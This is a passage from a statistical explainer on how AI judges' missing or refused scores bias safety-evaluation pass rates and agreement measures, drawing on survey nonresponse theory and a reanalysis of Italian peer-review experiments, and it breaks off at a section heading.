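| True results | 60 of 100 pass | 95 of 100 pass | 77.5% | none |
| Example A | 30 of 50 pass | 95 of 100 pass | 83.3% | 5.8 points too high |
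| Example B | 60 of 75 pass | 75 of 75 pass | 90.0% | 12.5 points too high |

Both examples are missing 50 of the 200 scores. A's missing scores are all in one category and B's are spread evenly across categories, yet the error in B is more than twice as large. A test for equal unscored rates across categories would flag A but not B.

Example A is also easier to correct. Its two category rates, 60% and 95%, are still right, and averaging them recovers the original 77.5%. Averaging the category rates in example B still gives 90%, because both are too high.

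### Splitting the error

The two errors can be separated for any number of categories, or strata. For stratum h, let

- W_h be its share of all outputs,
- θ_h its unscored rate,
- q_h the pass rate of its scored outputs, and
- u_h the pass rate that its unscored outputs would have had.

Let θ̄ be the overall unscored rate, which is the average of the θ_h weighted by W_h. The true pass rate P and the scored-only rate R are then

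P = Σ W_h [(1 − θ_h) q_h + θ_h u_h]

R = Σ W_h (1 − θ_h) q_h / (1 − θ̄)

Let Q = Σ W_h q_h be the average of the scored pass rates q_h, with each stratum weighted by its share W_h of all outputs, scored or not. The error R − P is then the sum of R − Q and Q − P.

R and Q average the same pass rates with different weights. In R, stratum h has the weight W_h (1 − θ_h)/(1 − θ̄), which differs from W_h by −W_h (θ_h − θ̄)/(1 − θ̄). Multiplying this difference by q_h and adding up the strata gives a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together, with a minus sign and divided by the share of outputs scored. Q and P differ only in how they treat the unscored outputs, since Q assumes that these pass at the rate q_h and P uses their real rate, u_h. The full error is therefore

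R − P = −Cov_W(θ, q)/(1 − θ̄) + Σ W_h θ_h (q_h − u_h)

The first term is composition bias. If the judge skips more outputs in categories where the model does badly, the covariance is negative and the reported rate is too high. If it skips more where the model does well, the rate is too low. The term is zero when every category has the same unscored rate, or when every category has the same scored pass rate, since the mix of categories then doesn't affect the overall rate.

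The second term is within-stratum bias. W_h θ_h is the number of unscored outputs in a category as a share of all outputs, and q_h − u_h is the pass rate of the category's scored outputs minus that of its unscored ones. Equal unscored rates across categories don't reduce this difference. However, the term can't exceed the overall unscored rate, because two pass rates can differ by at most 100 points.

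In example A, the covariance is −0.04375. Dividing it by 0.75, the share of outputs with scores, gives a composition bias of 5.8 points. The within-stratum bias is zero. In example B, the composition bias is zero. Weapons adds 0.5 × 0.25 × (80% − 0%), or 10 points, to the within-stratum bias, and fraud adds 0.5 × 0.25 × (100% − 80%), or 2.5 points.

The two terms can also cancel. Suppose the judge in example A had skipped 39 passes and 11 failures among the weapons outputs, perhaps because it would not process the requests that the model had refused. The scored-only rate would be 116 out of 150, or 77.3%, which is almost exactly right, but only because a composition bias of about +8.8 points happens to offset a within-stratum bias of −9 points. A tester who noticed the uneven gaps and averaged the two category rates would remove only the composition bias and get 68.5%, a much worse estimate.

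The strata determine how much of the error falls under each term. If nobody had recorded the categories in example A, the whole set would be one stratum, and all 5.8 points would count as within-stratum bias. Recording the categories moves that error into the composition term, where testers can correct it.

This favours narrow categories, but only up to a point. Greenshtein and Ritov (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Likelihood Estimators and their applications to stratified sampling and post-stratification*, discuss unemployment surveys in which neighbourhoods with more unemployment respond less. They call it a "hope" that respondents in a small enough stratum resemble everyone else in it. Finer strata make this hope more reasonable but are also more likely to contain no respondents.

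In one simulation, half the strata had 20% unemployment and an average of two respondents each, while the other half had 80% unemployment and an average of half a respondent. The true overall rate was 50%. Averaging the strata that had at least one respondent gave 38.5%, because most of the high-unemployment strata had no respondents and were left out.

The Portuguese safety prompts that Menezes and colleagues used have the same problem. If each prompt is a stratum, the two prompts that Claude refused to mark have no scored outputs, so q_h is undefined for them and the formula can't be used without merging prompts.

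### Why the score is missing

Each term of the error depends on the process that determines which scores go missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can safely ignore that process. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credits Rubin with the three categories of missing data that statisticians now use, and a judge's missing scores can fall into any of them.

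Scores are missing completely at random when every output has the same chance of losing its score, as is usually the case when a brief network fault interrupts scoring. The missing scores then don't bias the pass rate in either direction, and the main drawback is a smaller sample.

When a run ends early, the missing scores may seem to be spread evenly when they aren't. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran out of API credit while testing judges on a set of 260 rows, after Claude Sonnet had finished 44 and Claude Opus 170. Running out of credit has nothing to do with the content of the remaining rows, but if a safety team scores its outputs one harm category at a time, the last categories will have no scores. Shuffling the outputs before scoring avoids this.

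Scores are missing at random, given known features, when the chance of a missing score depends on something the testers have recorded, such as the prompt or its category, and, once that feature is known, doesn't depend on whether the output would pass. Claude's refusals in the Manacá comparison seem to fit, since they depended on the prompt, regardless of the model's reply. Example A fits too, because the category affects the chance of a missing score but the quality of the reply doesn't. If the strata capture the right feature, within-stratum bias is then zero on average, but composition bias can remain.

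Scores are missing not at random when the chance of a gap still depends on the missing result itself. This happens when a judge model declines to score a reply about weapons because it contains working instructions, or when a human reviewer skips the most disturbing items. Example B is an extreme case. Both terms can be non-zero, and we can't determine the size of the second from the recorded scores.

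The possible error from missing scores can be large compared with the reported rate. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a Claude judge had to give ten verdicts on each of 210 responses, but its output for 30 of the responses couldn't be read. Its error rate on the other 180 was 4.72%. If every unreadable verdict were wrong, the overall rate would be 18.3%.

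The name "missing at random" is confusing because it sounds like pure chance, which is what "missing completely at random" means. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found that even statisticians had used "missing at random" inconsistently.

Research on judges has the same problem. When Bellibatlu and colleagues asked models which of two passages was more relevant to a question about Covid-19, Claude Sonnet declined 24.7% of the time, Claude Opus 5.1% and Claude Haiku never. They call the missing verdicts "not missing at random" and warn that sensitive topics are most likely to drop out. DeShong and colleagues write that their missing scores "are not random" because the gaps cluster by judge, metric and, in one case, prompt length. Testers record these features and the topic, so the scores could still be missing at random in Rubin's sense. The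 distinction matters because testers can adjust for recorded features.

Zhang, Han and Wu (2017) point out in *A Unified Empirical Likelihood Approach to Testing MCAR and Subsequent Estimation* that data can show that scores aren't missing completely at random, but in general can't show that they are missing at random. Checking whether they are missing at random would require the missing values. Their own test compares the recorded features of complete cases with those of the whole sample. It has no power when missingness is unrelated to those features, as in example B, where an output's category doesn't help predict whether it has a score.

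### What surveys found about response rates

Survey statisticians usually write the error as a single covariance, a result that Bethlehem published in 1988:

bias ≈ Cov(y, π)/π̄

Here y is the quantity of interest, such as income, π is each person's probability of responding, and π̄ is the average of those probabilities. In a safety evaluation, y would be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and π would be the probability that an output gets a score. This version works with individual outputs, so it covers both terms of the error. Composition bias is the same formula applied to strata, with a minus sign because θ is the chance of a missing score and π is the chance of a recorded one.

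Flygare and Hedlin also give a more intuitive version in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*. The bias is roughly the correlation between y and π, times the spread of y, times the spread of π, divided by the average π. The response rate affects the bias only through that average. A survey with few respondents can therefore be accurate if the decision to respond is unrelated to the answers, but if the two are closely linked, even a survey with many respondents can be misleading.

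Flygare and Hedlin then ran two surveys on topics where they already knew the true answers from official records. In Solna, a Swedish municipality, 41% of the people they contacted responded. The average income was about 352,000 kronor in the whole sample and 383,000 among respondents, so relying on respondents would have overstated it by about 9%. Adjusting for age didn't help. In a university psychology department, only 28% responded, but the average salary was 45,012 kronor for respondents and 45,100 for everyone else. The survey with the lower response rate had almost no bias, although its 23 respondents are too few to support a firm conclusion.

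A compilation of 59 studies by Groves and Peytcheva, cited by the US National Academies, found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measured bias. Brick and Tourangeau (2017) reanalysed the same data in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*. They found important differences between studies as well as within them, and concluded that response rates are poor predictors of bias but "far from irrelevant".

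*Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025) studied 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020 and found that nonresponse bias had not increased as response rates fell. The study measured bias using respondents' sex, so it could have missed growing bias in other answers, such as political opinions. It also cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers, which found that surveys with higher response rates tended to have less bias.

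The weak relationship probably shouldn't reassure anyone who runs safety evaluations. Many people ignore a survey because they are busy or away, which often has little to do with their answers, but the bias can be substantial when the topic itself affects who responds. Flygare and Hedlin describe an experiment in which researchers presented a survey as being about either birds or shopping malls. The response rate was about 14 percentage points higher for the shopping version. Among people offered two dollars to take part, the share who reported watching birds was about 8 points higher in the bird version. Judge refusals look more like the bird survey, because the judge declines in response to the dangerous material that the evaluation is meant to count.

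A low unscored rate is still worth having, because the largest possible bias grows with nonresponse, as Jabkowski and colleagues note.

### When the worse model comes out ahead

Two models keep their ranking if their pass rates are off by the same amount in the same direction. The ranking reverses when the errors raise the worse model's rate, relative to the better model's, by more than the better model's true lead.

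Missing scores can make the less safe of two models look safer. The model from example A passes 60% of weapons prompts and 95% of fraud prompts, for a true pass rate of 77.5%. A rival that passes 64% and 96% has a true pass rate of 80%. If the judge scores all of the rival's outputs but only half of the first model's weapons outputs, the published pass rates are 80% for the rival and 83.3% for the first model.

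Missing scores can bias a comparison even when both models have the same total unscored rate. Suppose the judge also skips half of the rival's fraud outputs at random. Both models now have an unscored rate of 25%, but the rival's scored-only rate falls to 112 out of 150, or 74.7%, and it trails by almost nine points. Testers who compared only the total unscored rates would find no difference, so they need the rate for each model in each category.

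A common remedy is to compare models only on prompts with scores for both. Bellibatlu and colleagues do this when they compare judges, because each judge's results would otherwise exclude the items it refused to judge. In the example, if the judge skipped the same half of the weapons prompts for both models, and those prompts were typical of the category, the pass rates would be 83.3% and 85.3%. The rival would be ahead again, but by 2 points instead of 2.5.

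Shared gaps can still reverse a ranking when the models have different strengths. A third model that passes 70% of weapons prompts and 88% of fraud prompts has a true rate of 79%, better than the first model's 77.5%. If both models are missing scores for half the weapons prompts, the third model scores 82% and the first 83.3%, because fraud now counts for two-thirds of the total. The comparison is fair for the prompts that remain, but their mix differs from the one the testers chose. DeShong and colleagues analysed only replies that all five of their judges had scored on a given metric, and they say that their results describe only those replies.

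Within-stratum bias can also reverse a ranking, and it tends to favor the less safe model. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 prompts in a single harm category, and one gives 50 unsafe replies while the other gives 100. If the judge leaves half of each model's unsafe replies unscored, the pass rates among scored replies are 97.4% and 94.7%. The safer model still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 5 points to 2.7.

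Now suppose the second model's unsafe replies are more detailed, so the judge declines to score 80 of the 100, but still declines 25 of the first model's 50. The second model's pass rate rises to 900 out of 920, or 97.8%. It now ranks above the first model, even though it failed twice as often and its failures were more dangerous.

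## Survey estimation with missing ratings: the Italian peer-review experiments

An output can lack a score because nobody selected it for scoring or because the judge refused to score it. Random selection does little harm, since the testers know how likely each output was to be selected, but nobody knows in advance how likely a judge is to refuse. Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao faced both problems in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2020), which reanalysed two experiments by ANVUR, the Italian agency that evaluates university research.

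### The two experiments

The agency graded most science and engineering articles with a formula that combined an article's citations with a measure of its journal's standing. It sent other work to peer reviewers, then added the two sets of grades to rank universities and departments. If reviewers give lower grades than the formula does, a department is at a disadvantage when more of its work goes to reviewers. The agency graded a random sample of articles both ways to show that the two methods were interchangeable.

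The first experiment sampled 9,199 of the 99,005 articles submitted for 2004–2010, and the second sampled 7,667 of the 77,159 submitted for 2011–2014. Two reviewers graded each article, and two members of an expert panel then settled on a final peer grade.

If an article had many citations but appeared in a minor journal, or the reverse, the formula returned "inconclusive" instead of a grade. These articles resemble the outputs that an AI judge leaves unscored. The agency excluded the inconclusive articles when it calculated how well the two methods agreed, which cut the first sample to 7,597.

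Peer grades went missing only in the second experiment. The first ran alongside the national assessment, which needed a grade for every submission, and outside economics the reviewers didn't know they were part of an experiment. The second began after the assessment had ended. Reviewers knew its purpose and some refused, and 503 articles never got a peer grade. The agency left these articles out too, so its agreement figures covered 6,041 articles, 79% of the sample.

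The agency called the agreement in the first experiment "more than adequate". Baccini and De Nicolao (2015), in *Do they agree?*, disputed this and found good agreement only in economics and statistics. In a 2017 reply, Benedetto and colleagues defended the agency's analysis but corrected its economics figure from 61.04 to 54.17, which they attributed to an editing error in a table. The agency released the anonymised grades in April 2019, which made a full reanalysis possible.

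### Estimating from a sample

Baccini and colleagues use design-based inference, which treats the population's values as fixed and only the drawing of the sample as random. The population is all 99,005 submitted articles. Each has one formula result and one peer grade that it would get if reviewed, so the agreement across all of them is a single fixed but unknown number.

The agency used stratified random sampling, dividing the articles by field and drawing at random within each. An article's inclusion probability is its chance of being drawn. For physics, this was 9.4%, since the agency drew 1,412 of the 15,029 articles.

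The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each sampled value by its inclusion probability, so each sampled physics article stands for about 10.6 articles. For a value y_j and an inclusion probability π_j, the estimated population total is

Σ y_j / π_j, summed over the sample.

The estimate is right on average because an article with a one-in-ten chance of being drawn counts ten times when it is drawn.

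The weights matter most when testers sample some groups much more heavily than others. Suppose a team saves 1,000 outputs about weapons and 9,000 about fraud, and scores 100 of each. If 60 of the scored weapons outputs and 95 of the scored fraud outputs pass, the unweighted pass rate is 77.5%. Each scored weapons output stands for 10 saved ones and each scored fraud output for 90, so the weighted estimate is 91.5%.

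In the first Italian experiment, the sampling rates ranged only from 8.5% to 10.4%, so the weights barely mattered, and most of the agreement figures that Baccini and colleagues recalculated matched the agency's. The confidence intervals changed more. The agency had used a model-based formula, which treats each pair of grades as a random draw from an unknown probability distribution. The agency's interval for mathematics in the first experiment was 23 to 40, while the design-based interval was 25.2 to 38.3.

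Refusals are harder to handle. An article's chance of getting a peer grade is its inclusion probability, which the agency set, multiplied by the unknown chance that its reviewers agree to grade it. Correcting for refusals therefore requires assuming a model of how they arise. The simplest model gives every article the same chance of refusal, but the 503 missing grades were spread too unevenly across fields to fit it.

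### Cohen's kappa with missing grades

The experiments measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Two judges who each pass 95% of outputs at random will agree on 90.5% of them without reading anything. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so these two judges would score 0. The agency used a weighted version that gives partial credit when two grades are close. In the first experiment, "excellent" against "good" received 0.8 of full credit, and "excellent" against the lowest grade, "limited", received none.

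Baccini and colleagues calculated kappa in three ways, following *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2019). The first deletes every article that lacks either grade, as the agency had done. The second, which the statistician Gwet proposed, also measures observed agreement only on articles with both grades, but calculates chance agreement from all the grades that each method gave. The third keeps every article in the total and gives zero credit for agreement to those with a missing or inconclusive grade.

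The pooled results, with kappa multiplied by 100, were:

| Treatment of missing or inconclusive grades | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the articles | 34.15 | 26.10 |
| Keep their counts in the chance term | 35.76 | 27.31 |
| Give them zero weight | 23.28 | 20.88 |

All six estimates fall between 20 and 40, which is "weak" under the guideline used in the study, so the agency's claim of strong agreement doesn't hold under any treatment of the missing ratings. The choice of treatment still affects the estimates more than sampling error does. In the first experiment, the 95% interval is 32.64 to 35.66 with deletion and 22.23 to 24.33 with zero weights.

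### Why the three figures differ

Based on the published figures for the first experiment, observed agreement was about 74.5% and chance agreement about 61.3% when inconclusive articles were deleted. Including those articles in the counts of reviewers' grades does not change observed agreement but lowers chance agreement to about 60.3%, which accounts for the small rise in kappa.

With zero weights, about a sixth of the articles receive no credit. Observed agreement falls to about 61.4% and chance agreement to about 49.7%. The gap between them shrinks from 14.2 points to 11.7, while the largest possible gap, from chance agreement to 100%, grows from 39.7 to 50.3. Kappa is the first gap divided by the second, so it drops sharply.

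In the second experiment, the agency excluded a larger share of the sample, yet zero weights lowered kappa by less, and in economics and statistics they raised it from 30.85 to 31.54. The likely reason is how refusals were recorded in the data. Economics articles got their formula grade from a journal ranking, so none were inconclusive, and the 14 excluded articles should have lacked only a peer grade. But zero weights can raise kappa above the other two versions only if some articles count as missing both grades, so the calculation seems to have discarded the journal-based grades of those 14 articles too. When both grades are missing, observed agreement shrinks once, but chance agreement shrinks twice because it depends on the product of the two methods' grade shares.

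Some evidence suggests that the excluded articles were harder to grade. In the first experiment, the kappa between the two reviewers was 27.92 for articles that the formula could grade and 18.90 for inconclusive ones. In the second, the values were 23.50 and 19.85, with overlapping intervals. Baccini and colleagues conclude that dropping these articles presumably boosted the agency's figures. That seems likely, but we can't check it directly because the formula never graded the inconclusive articles.

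The agency also has a reasonable defence for deleting the inconclusive articles. In the real assessment, these went to peer reviewers, so the comparison without them measures agreement on the articles where the agency would rely on the formula. This defence doesn't cover the 503 articles without a peer grade.

### Is deletion a mistake?

De Raadt and colleagues recommend deletion. They started with complete sets of ratings, removed some, and checked how well each version of kappa recovered the original value. In one test, the true kappa was 0.80 and each rater lost about 10% of ratings at random. Deletion was off by 0.001 on average. Treating "missing" as an ordinary category, which is close to using zero weights, gave a result 0.244 too low. (Their version counts an item that neither rater scored as an agreement, whereas the Italian version gives it no credit.)

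Deletion also did fairly well when only ratings in one category could go missing, with an average error of about 0.06 at worst. But the simulated raters didn't skip items for being hard, which an AI judge may well do.

Warrens, de Raadt and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Kappa for Interobserver Agreement and Missing Data*, came closer to that situation in one simulation, where the items fell into two groups and ratings went missing more often in the group where the raters agreed less. Imputation, which fills each gap with a rating from a similar item and could take the group into account, was the least biased method. Deletion and Gwet's version were clearly more biased. Imputation might also work for an AI judge if a recorded feature, such as harm category, predicts both refusals and disagreement.

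Deletion and zero weights also measure different things. Deletion is meant to estimate how well two raters would agree if both had scored everything. Zero weights measure how often the process produces two matching scores, so each missing score lowers the result. A judge that scores only half the outputs, but agrees perfectly with people on those, would do well under deletion and badly under zero weights.

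### Checking an AI judge against people

Before trusting an AI judge, testers usually have people label a sample of outputs and then calculate agreement. If they use only the outputs that the judge scored, they face the same problem as the Italian agency. Suppose people label all 1,000 outputs from the earlier example:

| | People say safe | People say unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 840 | 15 | 855 |
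| Judge fails | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Judge gives no score | 40 | 60 | 100 |

On the 900 scored outputs, the judge's labels match human labels 97.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72, which many testers would accept. The judge catches 35 of the 50 unsafe outputs it scores, or 70%. But people found 110 unsafe outputs in the full set, so the judge catches only 32% of them.

With zero weights, kappa falls to 0.47. Keeping the counts in the chance term instead raises it to 0.81. People called only 5.6% of the scored outputs unsafe but 11% of all outputs, so including the unscored outputs lowers chance agreement from 90% to 85.1%, while observed agreement stays the same. The judge gets a better kappa because most of the outputs it skipped were unsafe, which makes this version of kappa a poor choice when the judge tends to refuse harmful material.

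None of the three figures shows how the judge would have scored the other 100 outputs. Kappa for the full set would be 0.87 if it had scored them all correctly and 0.29 if it had scored them all incorrectly. Testers can narrow that range by having the judge score some of the skipped outputs, perhaps with reworded instructions, but those scores may not match what the original instructions would have produced.

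Testers should therefore publish the deletion figure along with the number of outputs the judge skipped and how people labelled them. The deletion figure fairly measures the judge's part of the work if people will score whatever the judge skips in the real evaluation. If the skipped outputs will be dropped instead, a high kappa is little evidence that the pass rate is right.

For this to work, people need to label the outputs that the judge skipped, as Dahir did, and the software needs to keep those labels. If the software deletes a human label whenever the judge's score is missing, as seems to have happened to the journal-based grades in the Italian data, the zero-weight kappa in the example rises from 0.47 to 0.54 and the 60 unsafe outputs disappear from the results.

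The people doing the labelling shouldn't see the judge's verdicts either. The Italian reviewers could see an article's citation data where it was available, and in economics they knew how the agency ranked the journals. Economics had a kappa of 54.17 in the first experiment, where it followed a different procedure from the other fields, and 30.85 in the second, where it followed the same one. Baccini and De Nicolao (2021) later returned to the economics result, asking in their title whether it was "just an artifact".

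## The exact test for equal unscored rates

ANVUR maintained that no research field had lost a disproportionate share of its peer grades in the second experiment, and Baccini and colleagues devised a test to check this. Safety testers can apply the test to harm categories if its assumptions hold.

### A model of how scores go missing

Suppose there are L strata. In stratum h, the testers try to score n_h outputs, and x_h of them end up unscored. The test assumes that each output in stratum h goes unscored with probability θ_h, independently of every other output. The number of unscored outputs, X_h, then has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n_h tosses of a biased coin:

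P(X_h = x) = C(n_h, x) θ_h^x (1 − θ_h)^(n_h − x)

Here C(n_h, x) is the number of ways to choose x outputs from n_h.

The Italian case needs an extra step because the agency sampled only about a tenth of the articles. Baccini and colleagues first apply the model to all N_h articles in a field, so the number that would lack a peer grade is binomial. Given that number, the number of these articles in a sample of n_h follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Averaging over the possible field totals gives a binomial distribution again, with n_h in place of N_h and the same θ_h. Drawing an article at random doesn't change its chance of a refusal, as long as the sampling and the refusals are unrelated.

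The test is therefore model-based, unlike the paper's design-based agreement estimates, because it treats the refusals as random too.

The change affects what "equal rates" means. In a fixed population, rates are equal only if exactly the same fraction of articles in every field lacked a grade, which is almost never true. Most safety teams also try to score every output, so they have no sampling error. If a judge skips 3% of one category and 5.5% of another, a purely design-based analysis can only confirm that the two rates differ. The model lets testers check whether a single underlying rate could have produced both.

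Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. One Italian reviewer might have turned down several articles at once, and one network fault can erase a hundred scores in a row. The test would count those hundred missing scores as separate pieces of evidence, so a single fault could be mistaken for a difference in rates. Giving the same prompts to several models causes a similar problem, which calls for an adapted version of the test.

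### The hypothesis and the statistic

The null hypothesis, H0, is that every stratum has the same unscored rate: θ_1 = θ_2 = … = θ_L = θ. The alternative is that at least one stratum has a different rate.

Other tests with similar names have different purposes. Li, Tang and colleagues, in *Testing the equality of risk difference among multiple incomplete two-way contingency tables*, test whether the change between two medical visits is the same for side effects as for therapeutic effects when some patients' results are missing. They assume the results are missing at random and compare the outcomes, which the Italian test does not use.

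Let y be the total number of unscored outputs and n the total number of outputs. The observed rate in stratum h is θ̂_h = x_h/n_h, and the overall rate is θ̂ = y/n. The test statistic is

R = Σ n_h (θ̂_h − θ̂)² / [θ̂(1 − θ̂)]

R is zero when every stratum has the same observed rate, and it grows as the rates differ more. A given gap raises R more in a large stratum, where chance has less effect on the rate.

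This is Pearson's chi-squared statistic in a shorter form. The textbook section *Chi-Square Test of Homogeneity* defines that statistic as (observed − expected)²/expected, summed over every cell of a table. Each stratum has two cells, one for unscored outputs and one for scored outputs, with expected counts n_h θ̂ and n_h(1 − θ̂). If a stratum has three more unscored outputs than expected, it has three fewer scored ones, so the two cells have the same numerator. Adding the two fractions gives the stratum's term in R, because 1/θ̂ + 1/(1 − θ̂) = 1/[θ̂(1 − θ̂)].

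The usual next step is to compare R with a chi-squared distribution with L − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives an approximate P-value, the probability of an R at least this large if H0 is true. The approximation works well with large counts. Baccini and colleagues avoid it because the sample can't grow beyond the population and some counts may be very small.

The second reason matters more for safety testers. The textbook section sets a minimum of five successes and five failures in each group for a comparison of two proportions. If a judge leaves 2% of outputs unscored, a category needs 250 outputs before testers can expect five unscored ones.

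### Removing the unknown rate

Even if H0 is true, the probability of a given set of counts depends on θ, which is unknown. Five unscored outputs out of 20 would be extremely unlikely if θ were 1%, but unsurprising if it were 20%.

The test avoids this problem by conditioning on the total. It compares the real counts only with other ways of distributing the same y unscored outputs among the strata. Under H0, the probability of a particular set of counts is

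Π C(n_h, x_h) × θ^y (1 − θ)^(n − y)

where Π means multiplying over all the strata. The total is also binomial, and its probability is

C(n, y) × θ^y (1 − θ)^(n − y)

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the probability of the counts given the total. The terms with θ cancel, which leaves

P(x_1, …, x_L | y) = Π C(n_h, x_h) / C(n, y)

If six of 60 outputs are unscored and all 60 had the same chance of losing their score, every set of six is equally likely, whatever that chance was. The unscored counts per category then follow a multivariate hypergeometric distribution. Fixing the total at six loses little evidence, because the total alone gives almost no information about whether the categories have different rates.

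The exact P-value is the combined probability of all arrangements whose R is at least as large as the observed one. It is exact only in the sense that the calculation needs no large-sample approximation, and it can still be badly wrong if the scores didn't go missing independently.

### Three categories worked by hand

Suppose a judge tries to score 20 outputs in each of three harm categories and leaves 0, 1 and 5 of them unscored. The overall unscored rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%, and the three observed rates are 0%, 5% and 25%. Then

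R = 20 × (0.10² + 0.05² + 0.15²) / (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.70 / 0.09 = 7.78

There are 50,063,860 ways to choose six outputs from 60. The table groups them by how many fall in each category, in any order.

| Unscored outputs per category | Number of ways | Probability under H0 | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 6,859,000 | 13.7% | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 25,992,000 | 51.9% | 1.11 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 3,898,800 | 7.8% | 3.33 |
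| 4, 1, 1 | 5,814,000 | 11.6% | 3.33 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 5,523,300 | 11.0% | 4.44 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 1,860,480 | 3.7% | 7.78 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 116,280 | 0.2% | 13.33 |

For example, there are C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways to choose five outputs from one category and 20 ways to choose one from another, which gives 15,504 × 20 = 310,080 combinations. The counts five, one and zero can be assigned to the three categories in six ways, so the total is 1,860,480.

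Only the last two rows have an R of at least 7.78. Together they cover 1,976,760 of the 50,063,860 ways, so the exact P-value is 0.039. The chi-squared approximation with two degrees of freedom gives 0.020, about half the exact value. *Chi-Square Test of Homogeneity* also lists the deviance as a second statistic, and its approximate P-value here is 0.014. Its exact P-value is also 0.039, because the same two rows have the largest values of both statistics.

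The approximations do badly because each category has only two expected unscored outputs. R can take only six values, while the chi-squared curve is smooth. The next P-value above 0.039 is 0.15, so a tester who rejects equal rates whenever P is below 0.05 would wrongly reject them 3.9% of the time in this setting, slightly less than the intended 5%.

In Dahir's test, the Claude judge declined to score 12 of 400 English outputs and 22 of 400 Somali ones. The same method gives an exact P-value of 0.11, and the approximation gives 0.08. If the 800 outputs are independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so these counts are weak evidence that the judge declines Somali text more often.

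### The Monte Carlo version

Listing every arrangement soon becomes impractical. The 503 missing Italian grades could fall among 11 fields in about 3 × 10^20 ways. Baccini and colleagues suggest a Monte Carlo method instead, which estimates the P-value from a large number of random arrangements:

1. Calculate R for the real counts and call it r.
2. Choose y outputs at random from all n, and record how many fall in the first stratum. A program can do this with a single draw from a hypergeometric distribution.
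3. Remove the first stratum and repeat the draw for the second, using the outputs and the unscored places that remain. Continue through the first L − 1 strata. The last stratum gets whatever is left.
4. Calculate R for the simulated counts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times, and let k be the number of simulations in which R is at least r.
6. Report P = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

In the three-category case, one simulation might put three of the six unscored outputs in the first category. The second draw distributes the other three among the remaining 40 outputs. If one falls in the second category, the third gets two. R is 1.11 for this arrangement, below 7.78, so the simulation doesn't add to k.

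Instead of using hypergeometric draws, a tester can shuffle the "scored" and "unscored" labels among all the outputs and count them again, which gives the same distribution but takes longer.

The ones added in step 6 count the real data as one of the possible arrangements, so the P-value can never be zero. The smallest possible P-value with B simulations is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.001 for 999 simulations and 0.0001 for 9,999. If none of 999 simulations reaches r, the tester should report P = 0.001.

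The number of simulations also affects precision. With a true P-value of 0.039, 999 simulations will usually give an estimate between 0.027 and 0.052, so it could fall on either side of 0.05. With 9,999 simulations, the range is about 0.036 to 0.043.

The arrangements (0, 1, 5) and (5, 0, 1) have the same R, but a computer may get values that differ in the last decimal place because it adds the terms in a different order. If the program misses some ties as a result, the P-value in this example could drop from 0.039 to 0.009. Treating values within a tiny tolerance of r as equal to r prevents this. When all the strata are the same size, the program can instead compare Σ x_h², which is always a whole number and ranks the arrangements in the same order as R.

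### The Bayes factor

A P-value measures how surprising the counts would be if the rates were equal, but not whether unequal rates would explain them better. Baccini and colleagues therefore also derive a Bayes factor, B10. This is the probability of the observed counts if each stratum has its own rate, divided by their probability if all strata share one rate. A B10 of 10 means the counts are ten times as probable under unequal rates as under a shared rate, and a B10 of 0.1 means the reverse.

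Both probabilities depend on a prior, the plausibility assigned to each rate before anyone saw the data. Baccini and colleagues use uniform priors, which make every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. Each count from 0 to n_h then has a probability of 1/(n_h + 1).

If the strata have separate rates, the probability of the whole set of counts is therefore 1/Π(n_h + 1). If they share a rate, the total y has a probability of 1/(n + 1), and the counts given that total follow the hypergeometric formula. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

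B10 = (n + 1) C(n, y) / Π [(n_h + 1) C(n_h, x_h)]

The paper writes the same result with Beta functions.

In the three-category case, the counts 0, 1 and 5 have a probability of 1/21³, or 1 in 9,261, under separate rates. Under a shared rate, their probability is 1/61 × 310,080/50,063,860, or about 1 in 9,849. The Bayes factor B10 is the first probability divided by the second, 1.06. If equal and unequal rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability of unequal rates is now 52%. The P-value of 0.039 would count as significant by the usual standard, but the Bayes factor is almost no evidence either way.

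The two measures diverge mainly because of the prior. With uniform priors, the unequal-rates model spreads its probability over all 9,261 possible sets of counts, including ones like 20, 3 and 14. Half of its prior probability for each category is on unscored rates above 50%. This leaves little probability for the real counts, which are all low, even though unequal rates fit them better than equal rates do. The P-value doesn't depend on how the unequal-rates model spreads its probability.

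The answer changes if we use a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9 as the prior for every rate, shared or separate. This prior has an average of 10% and gives low rates more weight than high ones. B10 is then 9.1, so someone who started at even odds would put the chance of unequal rates at 90%. A prior of this kind seems more sensible than a uniform one because published unscored rates in safety evaluations are mostly a few percent or less, but testers should choose it before they see the counts.

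The P-value and the Bayes factor can also diverge more in larger samples. Suppose each category has 2,000 outputs, with 178, 196 and 226 unscored. The rates are 8.9%, 9.8% and 11.3%, and the P-value is about 0.04 again. With uniform priors, B10 is now 0.012, which favours equal rates by 80 to 1. Uniform priors spread each rate evenly between 0 and 100%, so they give little probability to three different rates this close together.

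For most safety evaluations, the P-value is easier to report than the Bayes factor because it needs no prior. The Bayes factor is useful when testers want evidence for equal rates. A large P-value can't provide that evidence, because it may only mean that there were too few outputs to detect a difference.

### The Italian counts

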